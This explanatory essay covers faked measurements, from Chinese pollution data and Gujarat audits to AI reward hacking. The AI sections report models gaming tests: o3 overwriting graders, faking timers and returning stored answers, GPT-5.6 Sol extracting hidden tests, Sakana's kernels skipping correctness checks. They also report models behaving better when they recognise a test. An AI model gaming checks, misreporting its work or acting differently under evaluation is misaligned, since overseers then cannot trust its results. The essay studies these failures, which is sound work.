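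The researchers found a suspicious drop in the PM10 data of 61 cities, or 55 percent, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. The abstract of the published version, *Effortless Perfection* (2014), rounds this to about 50 percent. At the level of certainty they chose, chance alone would flag only five or six cities. When they tested arbitrary limits that carried no reward, they found almost no drops. However, they also flagged 26 cities for sulphur dioxide, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day.

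Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because it assumes that honest readings would vary smoothly around the limit. The magnitude of θ is also a poor measure of how much pollution officials hid. In a separate test, they paired neighbouring cities and compared their reported pollution on days with similar weather and visibility. Nine of 13 pairs showed suspicious differences, mostly on clear days with little wind. Ghanem and Zhang suggest that residents are less likely to doubt a good reading when they can see a long way. This test assumes that neighbouring cities would have the same pollution in the same weather, which may not be true if, for example, one is closer to the sea.

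### Before and after automatic monitoring

The US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly pollution readings in 2008. They were usually higher than the official ones, and public distrust grew. China's government responded with new standards and an automated national network whose stations sent their data to the central government in real time. Previously, local environmental bureaus had collected the readings and passed them on without outside validation, so they could leave out the worst hours or write lower numbers.

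The switch to automated monitoring let researchers measure faking at all levels of pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared PM10 readings from 654 stations in 123 cities shortly before and after each city automated. The stations kept their old PM10 instruments, so new equipment could not explain a sudden change. The American Economic Association's summary of the 2022 published version describes the same sample.

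Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The researchers express this as 35 percent of the average after automation, which was 99.5. The increase would be larger as a percentage of the earlier reports. For example, a station that went from reporting 65 to reporting 100 would show a 54 percent rise.

A real surge in pollution could also have caused the jump. To check, Greenstone and colleagues used data from two American satellites that measure how much haze blocks sunlight. Neither the satellite data nor the readings from American diplomatic posts in five cities showed a jump when cities automated their monitoring. The researchers also found no bunching of readings below the official limits after automation.

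City governments could automate before their deadline, so they might have done so when pollution was about to fall, making the change harder to see. In the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms. The government also began to require 20 hours of data for a daily average instead of 12, but the researchers found that this could not explain the result.

The satellite check is limited because haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere is only a rough guide to particles near the ground, and because the researchers compared it month by month, although the station readings were daily. They also used satellite and weather data to estimate what cities should have reported before automation. This estimate put the true average 29 percent above the reported one, a smaller gap than the sudden jump suggests.

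Cheating varied by city. Among 74 cities with enough data to study separately, 33 had a statistically clear jump, and the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Underreporting was greater in poorer cities, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of faking in richer ones. The two studies cover different years and measure different things. Ghanem and Zhang's test could flag a rich city that often lowered readings slightly to get under the blue-sky limit, even if it hid little pollution overall, and could miss a poor city that lowered all its readings by the same amount.

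After automation, monthly online searches for anti-haze face masks roughly tripled. People may have learned that the air was worse than they had thought, but the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time.

Automation made it harder to alter readings as they were sent to Beijing, but officials could still tamper with the monitors. This happened in Xi'an three years after the first cities automated. Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police arrested five Xi'an officials in October 2016 and that China's top court and prosecutors cracked down on such tampering that December. But in March 2017, the head of the environmental bureau in Linfen asked an official to "beautify" the city's data. According to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*, those who did it were promised 3,000 yuan a month and given masks, hats,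 helmets and gloves to hide their identities. Courts punished 16 people.

Staff at a Beijing waste company logged into the monitor on an incinerator and changed the sulphur dioxide "slope", a setting that converts the instrument's signal into a concentration, according to China Development Brief's *First environmental pollution criminal case cracked down in Beijing*. The monitor then sent false readings to the authorities in real time. Comparing it with nearby monitors would not have helped much, because no other instrument measured the same chimney.

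### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Regulators often rely on visiting auditors to measure a factory's pollution. Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits with pollution readings from three visits. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, an arrangement common in many countries and industries. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees, while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Auditors had therefore probably been skipping some of the measurements.

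The researchers worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again, typically about ten days after the audit.
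- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they could not win future contracts by being lenient. If an auditor faked readings at ten visits, each with an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, the chance of avoiding every recheck would be 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

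Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The results were clearest for airborne particles from boilers, which were limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows how many readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of that limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
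| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The colleges found that 59 percent of readings under the old system exceeded the limit, while auditors had reported only 7 percent above it. These results count against innocent explanations for the 73 percent, such as plants cleaning their smoke just enough to comply or regulators setting the limit where most plants already were. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors who did not want to pay for a measurement wrote down a figure just below the limit. If so, some faked readings made a plant look dirtier than it was.

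Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, higher pay alone would not stop a plant from offering a bribe, and rechecks would have less effect if a lenient auditor could still expect plants to rehire him.

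About six months after the last audits, a survey found that plants in the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system made the overall difference larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

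The dirtiest plants improved most, but the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Many plants were too far over the limits to get within them. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, the colleges' checks found an average of 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, so a plant could make a large reduction and still break the law.

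Plants had reason to worry about an accurate report because Gujarat's regulator imposed its harshest penalties on the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. More honest audits might have less effect where regulators rarely act on them.

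## Trained AI systems that faked a measurement

Gujarat's auditors knowingly recorded false figures, but some AI systems have produced false readings that nobody planned. Developers trained these systems to get high scores, and faking the readings scored well.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If a faked result scores as well as a real one, training reinforces the behavior that produced it. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to reward. NIST, the American standards agency, warns developers to design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking.

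Even an accidental quirk in scoring can shape a system's behaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a scoring model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their answers to train further models, which picked up the habit too. The goblins were easy to spot, but training can reinforce a habit of faking test results in the same way.

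### The robot hand and the camera

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots for such goals by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. A program called a reward predictor learned from these choices, and training then rewarded the robot according to its predictions. If the predictor gives clip A a total reward of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, it expects people to prefer A with this probability:

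P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

For example, if A's reward is 2 and B's is 0, the probability is about 88 percent. If people choose each clip half the time, the best-fitting rewards are equal.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People who can't tell a fake grasp from a real one will choose each about equally often, and the reward formula based on their choices will then give both the same reward. A fake grasp is probably also easier to learn, since the hand only has to be in line between the camera and the object.

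Christiano and colleagues had allowed for human error by assuming that people answered at random 10 percent of the time. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but the camera angle misled every viewer in the same direction, so asking more people to watch the same clips would not have helped.

The developers noticed the fake themselves. They kept the single camera but added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could more easily judge how far the hand was from the object.

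### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose simulated organisms surprised them. One researcher, Charles Ofria, worked with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. He wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each new mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

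Replication in the main environment sped up anyway. Ofria found that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs used in the test environment. The test correctly measured them as slow, but they replicated quickly once they were back in the main environment. These programs were far too simple to understand what a test was. Mutants that happened to stall on the test inputs avoided deletion, and their descendants spread.

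Ofria changed the test inputs to resemble those of the main environment. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to randomly perform or skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Testing each organism ten times and deleting it after any fast result would have reduced that chance to 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Ofria instead tracked replication speeds along each family line in the main environment and deleted any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This removed the difference between test and normal conditions, as the West Virginia team did by driving Volkswagens on the road.

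### Sakana's speed-up claims

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write *kernels*, short programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics chip. The system generated many kernels, measured their speed and based new attempts on the best ones. An automatic check compared each kernel's output with that of PyTorch, standard software for building AI models. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch.

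Sakana had already thrown out some early results after discovering that the system was reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run. But it had missed another fault in its evaluation code, which in some cases let a kernel skip the correctness check, so a kernel could be extremely fast without giving correct results. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits the discovery to a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. By 24 February Sakana had admitted this fault and other exploits, and apologised. The company said it had made the evaluation more robust and would revise its paper and results.

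In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the same company returned to the subject in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel problems, and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the fake speed-ups were 50 to 120 times.

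A few such results are enough to change an average this much. Suppose 98 genuine kernels are each 1.5 times faster than PyTorch, and two fakes appear to be 80 times faster. The average speedup is (98 × 1.5 + 2 × 80) / 100, or about 3.1, which is roughly twice the speedup of any genuine kernel.

Some of the loopholes involved no false measurement. KernelBench tested each kernel on only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel could contain the right output for those inputs and be useless for others. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes precise specifications for kernels, describes some that passed the benchmark but silently failed on other inputs they were supposed to handle. In those cases, the check was correct that the output was right, just as the instruments correctly measured a Volkswagen's exhaust in the laboratory. Unlike the car, the kernel did not have to detect a test, because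 the benchmark used the same inputs every time. Lange and colleagues' new benchmark therefore varies the inputs and starting conditions, and measures running time in several ways.

Developers of other systems have since caught similar fakes. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which presents another benchmark for kernels, reports that some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) hid work from the timer. One kernel did the calculation in an initial run, left the correct output in memory, and did no work in the timed runs. Stuxnet similarly showed plant operators genuine pressure readings from earlier, but the kernel's stored output was still correct and only its running time was false.

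In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (August 2026), agents reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times after learning to return stored answers. The researchers recognised the figures as implausible and added rules against the practice to every agent's instructions. They rely on these rules and their evaluation procedure because nobody on the team reviews the kernel code.

### How o3 changed the timer and the grader

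METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 while testing it before release. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast kernel. The grader timed the kernel and compared its output with a correct answer the grader had calculated beforehand. The model's program found this answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

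In another run, o3 redefined equality so that the grader accepted any output as a match. In a third task, it replaced the function that judged solutions to programming problems with one that always reported success. Its program then printed 100 percent accuracy for trivial solutions.

Rates varied greatly between tasks. RE-Bench consists of AI research tasks, and HCAST is a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR gives these figures for an early version of o3:

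| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Build a solver for programming problems | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Speed up a language-model script | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| All RE-Bench tasks counted | 39 of 128 | 30% |
| All HCAST tasks | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% |

In RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which may have made the function easier to bypass and alerted o3 to that possibility. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different software to run the model on them.

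These figures include failed attempts and behavior other than faking measurements. In the programming task, for example, o3 often searched for answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned the habit in training. In an HCAST task, o3 ignored a requirement to use a particular programming language, but this did not falsify a measurement.

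METR found the RE-Bench cases by looking for unusually high scores and reading those runs by hand. For tasks where it found reward hacking, it read all the other runs and found many failed attempts at it. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so a faked success can get the same score as a real one. For those tasks, METR had another AI model read o3's work and flag suspicious runs for a person to examine.

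To compare these two methods, METR applied both to runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases, the AI reader found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the number each method found and divide by the number they both found:

(4 × 3) / 2 = 6

Since the two methods found five different cases between them, this suggests they missed about one. But the numbers are tiny, and the formula only works if the two methods miss cases independently of each other. A fake with an ordinary score and no suspicious text would escape both. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

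METR also asked o3 whether its plan to copy the grader's answer matched the user's intention. o3 answered "no" all ten times, although on some other tasks it reliably said that its reward hacking was what users wanted. The ten answers show that o3 could recognise its plan as cheating when asked. They are weaker evidence of why it cheated, since METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran the script task 20 times with each of several instructions and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to reward hack. It did so in 16 runs with the original instructions, 16 with "Please do not cheat", 14 with "Please do not reward hack", and 19 with a request to use only methods that the designer probably intended. With only 20 runs for each instruction, chance could explain these differences. Still, the results give reason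 to doubt that the rules in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* would be enough without a good evaluation procedure.

METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models did. But on rare occasions people have failed to start their clock on time, and METR acknowledges that they might try more elaborate methods if they didn't have such simple ones.

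### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Reward hacking can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR's main measure is the 50 percent *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates it from more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

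In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work designed to reveal hidden tests and extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The grader then recorded success on tasks that the model had not solved as intended.

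The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way cheating is counted can change the estimated horizon. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats successfully four times and fails three times. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 percent, which suggests a horizon below 16 hours. Counting it as success gives 70 percent, which suggests a horizon above 16 hours. Excluding the four cheating runs leaves three successes in six, which suggests a horizon of about 16 hours.

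None of these treatments shows what the model could have done honestly in the runs where it cheated. Counting those runs as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks legitimately, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all of METR's data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

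METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and some of those scores, and had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR states that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

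The following month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored.

### Models that recognise a test

Ofria's organisms behaved differently in the test environment because they received different inputs there than in the main environment. A language model may have far more clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking scenario or a file containing a scoring program. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

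Researchers often estimate evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that this rate had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. This shows that awareness can increase during training, but a single run does not show how common it is in the models people use. Counting mentions can also miss a model that recognises a test without saying so.

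Apollo and OpenAI also found that recognising a test changed how models behaved. Models took fewer covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to a task, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test of their behaviour. This could have been because models recognised tests more often in scenarios where they would have behaved well anyway, so the researchers altered the reasoning to check that awareness itself made a difference.

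Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argues that such training may have worked mostly for the right reasons, but that some of the improvement came from o3 learning to recognise tests. If so, the rate would be higher where the model sees no sign of a test.

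The size of the error depends on how often a model recognises tests and how much its behaviour then changes. If *a* is the share of tests it recognises, the measured rate of misbehaviour is:

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 5 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, researchers will measure 4.2 percent. If a later version recognises 80 percent, they will measure 1.8 percent, although it behaves no better in ordinary use.

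According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model and its tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results about the model's behaviour elsewhere, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. In June 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model reasoned about the test environment, but did not measure how much this changed its behaviour.

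Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. METR suggests that models might cheat on its programming tasks because they treat them as games where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. To test this, METR told o3 in one version of the script task that researchers would use its work to fight Alzheimer's disease, and asked it not to take shortcuts. o3 still planned to reward hack in 14 of 20 runs. But METR thinks the story was probably too contrived to convince o3, so it might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

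## What the cases have in common

People planned the fakes in the human cases, so those cases are easier to compare with one another than with the AI systems. The table lists the stage at which each fake entered (the world, the sensor, the record or the report) and a check that could have exposed it sooner.

| Case | False impression | Stage | Checks that it passed | Check that was available | What exposed it |
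|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Normal pressures and speeds | Stored record | Displays, alarms, inspection of the controller's program | Listening to the motors, examining network traffic | An antivirus company found the code |
| Fast16 | Wrong simulation results | The calculation | Most antivirus programs, perhaps a second computer | A run outside the network | Researchers studied an old sample |
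| Volkswagen | Clean exhaust on the road | The world, during tests | Official laboratory tests | Measuring exhaust on the road | A university did so |
| Madoff | Share trades and holdings | Record and report | Clients' and auditors' reviews, SEC examinations | Asking the custodian | Withdrawals in the 2008 crisis |
| Wirecard | 1.9 billion euros in trust accounts | Report | Yearly audits | Asking the bank | EY asked two banks, after newspaper reports |
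| Chinese harvests | Enormous grain yields | Report, sometimes the world | Leaders' visits | Weighing the grain in the stores | Grain shortages |
| Soviet deliveries | Meat, potatoes and cotton | Report | Comparing sellers' and buyers' records | Weighing the wagons | Ruined farms, complaints, investigations |
| Xi'an | Cleaner air | Sensor | Automatic hourly reporting | Looking inside the samplers | A national audit noticed low figures |
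| Gujarat | Factory pollution within limits | Report | The yearly audit system | An unannounced second measurement | Researchers made one |

Most of the missing checks were simple. Each would have tested for a side effect that the faker had not copied, such as the entry real shares leave in the custodian's books or the weight of real grain.

Some of the checkers were less careless than they look in hindsight. The environment ministry had no particular reason to open a sampler in Xi'an until the sampler's figures looked odd, whereas complaints had given the SEC strong reasons to call Madoff's custodian.

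### When faking pays

Someone who has to show a good result can produce it or fake it. If she cares only about money, she will fake it when

K + p × F < R

where K is the cost of the fake, p the chance that someone exposes it, F the penalty and R the cost of the real result.

Suppose a hundred factories must each keep their pollution down to 100 units, and a factory without a filter emits 200. A false reading costs 10,000 a year, the chance of exposure is 10 percent and the fine is 500,000. Faking therefore costs 10,000 + 0.1 × 500,000 = 60,000 on average. The cost of a filter varies evenly across the factories, from almost nothing to 100,000. The 60 factories whose filters cost less than 60,000 install them, and the other 40 fake their readings.

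The regulator now halves the limit to 50 units, which doubles the cost of every filter. But faking a reading of 50 is no harder than faking a reading of 100.

| | Limit of 100 | Limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that comply | 60 | 30 |
| Factories that fake | 40 | 70 |
| Total reported pollution | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Total real pollution | 14,000 | 15,500 |

Reported pollution halves while real pollution rises by 11 percent. To keep the number of fakers at 40 when it tightened the limit, the regulator would have to raise the chance of exposing a faker from 10 to 22 percent. The tighter limit would have reduced real pollution if the new filters had cost only a tenth more than the old ones, because the extra cleaning by honest factories would have outweighed the extra faking.

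Some of the real targets were almost impossible to meet. Larionov could not have tripled Ryazan's meat deliveries in a year however much he spent, so no realistic penalty for faking the figures would have made meeting the target honestly a better option.

He could have admitted failure, an option the formula leaves out. Suppose the regulator charges 20,000 to each factory that truthfully reports being over the limit. No factory would then pay 60,000 to fake its readings. The readings would be accurate, but under the original limit only 20 factories would fit filters, and real pollution would rise to 18,000 units, more than when 40 factories were cheating. Chinese officials during the Great Leap Forward had little reason to admit failure, because doing so could look like disloyalty.

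The formula also works less well once someone has been faking for years. Madoff carried on even when he expected the SEC to expose him within days, because he could have made his business honest only by replacing billions of missing dollars. The cost of the real result had grown to include everything he had failed to produce since the start, and a heavier penalty would have given him another reason to keep hiding the fraud.

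This may be why treating small frauds harshly can be a mistake. *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of misreporting by companies, concludes that leaving frauds below a certain size undetected can prevent large ones if punishments are steep enough. A manager who can admit to a small shortfall without being ruined has less reason to cover it with a bigger fraud the next year.

### Rewards for what can be measured

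A reward can distort honest work before anyone thinks of faking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure well. In its simplest form, her pay is

wage = a × measured performance + b

where b is a fixed sum and a is the strength of the incentive. If she had only one task, a larger a would make her work harder at it. With several tasks, it also draws her effort away from whatever the employer measures badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best value of a falls as the other tasks become harder to measure, and that it can be zero. The employer then does best to pay a fixed wage, even if one part of the work is easy to measure and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus.

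Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can also treat faking as a task, since it allows for activities that raise the measure without helping the employer, such as manipulating accounts. They discuss paying teachers by test scores, which critics worry will lead teachers to neglect curiosity and clear writing and teach only the basic skills on the test. A geography teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

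A fixed wage removes the reward for both, but it also removes the reward for hard work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task by reducing what people gain from competing activities. The Gujarat experiment did this by removing the auditors' reason to please the factories. Its rechecks also made accuracy measurable, so the researchers could safely pay auditors for it.

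None of this would have helped the engineers at Natanz, who were not rewarding the attackers for anything. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) draw a similar distinction within the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. In a *cobra effect*, a regulator's own reward gives somebody a reason to distort the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In *adversarial misalignment*, the other party already has its own aims and exploits the measure that the regulator relies on.

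The Soviet bonuses and China's blue-sky days fit the cobra effect, and each government could have reduced the faking by changing what it rewarded. Stuxnet is closer to adversarial misalignment. The attackers wanted to break the centrifuges regardless of what the plant measured, and they falsified the pressure readings because the operators relied on them. Iran could have defended itself only with better security and checks.

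### The arithmetic of several checks

Suppose that a single check catches half of all fakes. If five such checks are independent, a fake has to get past each in turn, and the chance of that is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

so about 3 percent of fakes survive. If all five rely on one source and the faker has corrupted it, they succeed or fail together. Any fake that passes one passes them all, so half survive, just as with a single check.

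Real checks usually fall somewhere between. Suppose that each check still catches half of all fakes, but that in a fifth of cases the faker controls a source on which every check depends. All the checks then fail together. In the remaining cases they work independently, and each misses 37.5 percent, which keeps its overall rate at half. The share of fakes that survive five checks is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^5 ≈ 0.21

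Ninety-five more checks of the same kind would only reduce this to 20 percent. One additional check that used a separate source and caught half of all fakes would cut it to about 10 percent.

The Madoff fund's statements, the auditors' approval, the SEC's examinations and the confidence of other investors all depended on papers from Madoff's office, though a prospective investor might have counted them as four separate reasons to trust the fund. In the Wirecard trial, Markus Braun argued in his defence that the regulator and the auditor had also believed the money existed. His argument has the same weakness if everyone was relying on the same forged letters.

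Fakers can also stop separate checks from being independent by recruiting the people who carry them out, as Uzbek cotton farms did with the mills. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases of people who misuse their jobs to enrich themselves. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the median loss was $324,000 when three or more people took part and $55,000 when one person acted alone. Companies often rely on one employee to check another, so collusion may have let these frauds grow. Large thefts may also need more people.

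More checks also bring more false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 companies are faking, and five independent checks each catch half of the fakers but wrongly flag 2 percent of honest companies, the checks together will flag nearly all of the fakers and about 95 honest companies. An official who investigates these flags will find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten, and may start to treat the next one as a nuisance.

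### The fakes that nobody found

Every known fake failed in the end, so some of what the cases have in common may have more to do with getting caught than with faking. For example, an independent check could have exposed every fake in the table, but a fake that no available check could expose would be missing from it. Madoff also had to pay out real cash, and the Xi'an officials had other monitors nearby. Fakers without such problems may never have been discovered.

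Exposing a fraud often depends on someone reporting it. In ACFE's sample of 2,402 frauds, tips exposed 43 percent, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A typical fraud had lasted 12 months before it was detected. Most of the frauds in the sample involved theft from an employer, which a colleague may be well placed to notice.

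False accounts at large companies come to light in more varied ways. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets of at least $750 million. They read about 800 news articles on each fraud to find out who had started its exposure. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management. Employees accounted for 17 percent of these, the news media and industry regulators for 13 percent each, auditors for about 10 percent and the SEC for 7 percent. When they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 percent. Judging by famous frauds may therefore lead people to overestimate the role of journalists in ordinary cases and underestimate that of employees.

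Employees learn about fraud at work, while outsiders have to search for it. But of the employees who reported fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers, and health care companies receive much of their income from the government. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent elsewhere.

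Auditors who expose a client's fraud also risk losing the client. Dyck and colleagues found that half of them did within about a year, compared with only about 15 percent of auditors when someone else exposed the fraud. An auditor who suspects fraud can therefore do better by leaving it for someone else to find, which is a milder form of the problem in Gujarat.

The same three economists later estimated how many frauds never come to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, made use of the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing the next Enron. Journalists and short sellers examined these companies more closely as well. The researchers took frauds that had begun before December 2001 and counted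 how many emerged by the end of 2003, at 353 former Andersen clients and at 2,404 other large companies. They then calculated:

share detected in normal times = rate of frauds revealed at other companies / rate revealed at former Andersen clients

If 20 in every 1,000 ordinary companies were found to have committed fraud, and 60 in every 1,000 former Andersen clients, then ordinary scrutiny would have caught one third of the fraud at ordinary companies. This assumes that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny found all the fraud at Andersen's former clients.

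The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. From 2004 to 2006, the two groups again had similar detection rates. If the scrutiny had only caused frauds to be found sooner, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer left to find in those years.

The second assumption is almost certainly false, so the method gives a maximum for the share of frauds that people detect. If the scrutiny found only three quarters of the frauds at Andersen's clients, for example, the true rate there was 80 in 1,000, and people detected a quarter of frauds in normal times.

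Dyck and colleagues put this share between 29 and 52 percent, depending on how they defined fraud. Their best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45. It combines 21 frauds that auditors had detected with 168 corrections to published accounts. The corrections exclude simple clerical errors but do not prove that anyone meant to deceive. The estimate also covers only large American companies around 2001, and nobody has a comparable natural experiment for harvest reports or sabotaged control systems.

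### Whether people mind a difference they cannot see

A Madoff client who opened her statement in 2006 could not have told it from an honest manager's. The fraud was already under way, but she had no reason to feel a loss until it was discovered in December 2008. Galbraith observed in *The Great Crash, 1929* that until an embezzlement is discovered, the thief has his gain and the victim "feels no loss", so people feel richer in total. He called the stock of undiscovered embezzlement the "bezzle". Kay, a British economist, defines it as the amount by which the world is better off before the discovery, and says Madoff's was the largest in history.

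Victims, and the officials who settle their claims, usually judge harm by what the victims actually received rather than by what the readings showed. The trustee in the Madoff case, for example, treated no client as better off for having read years of pleasing account statements. Buyers of diesel cars have sued over extra NOx emissions that they could not have noticed while driving. If they win, it will be because of what they received when they bought the car, even though they learned about it much later.

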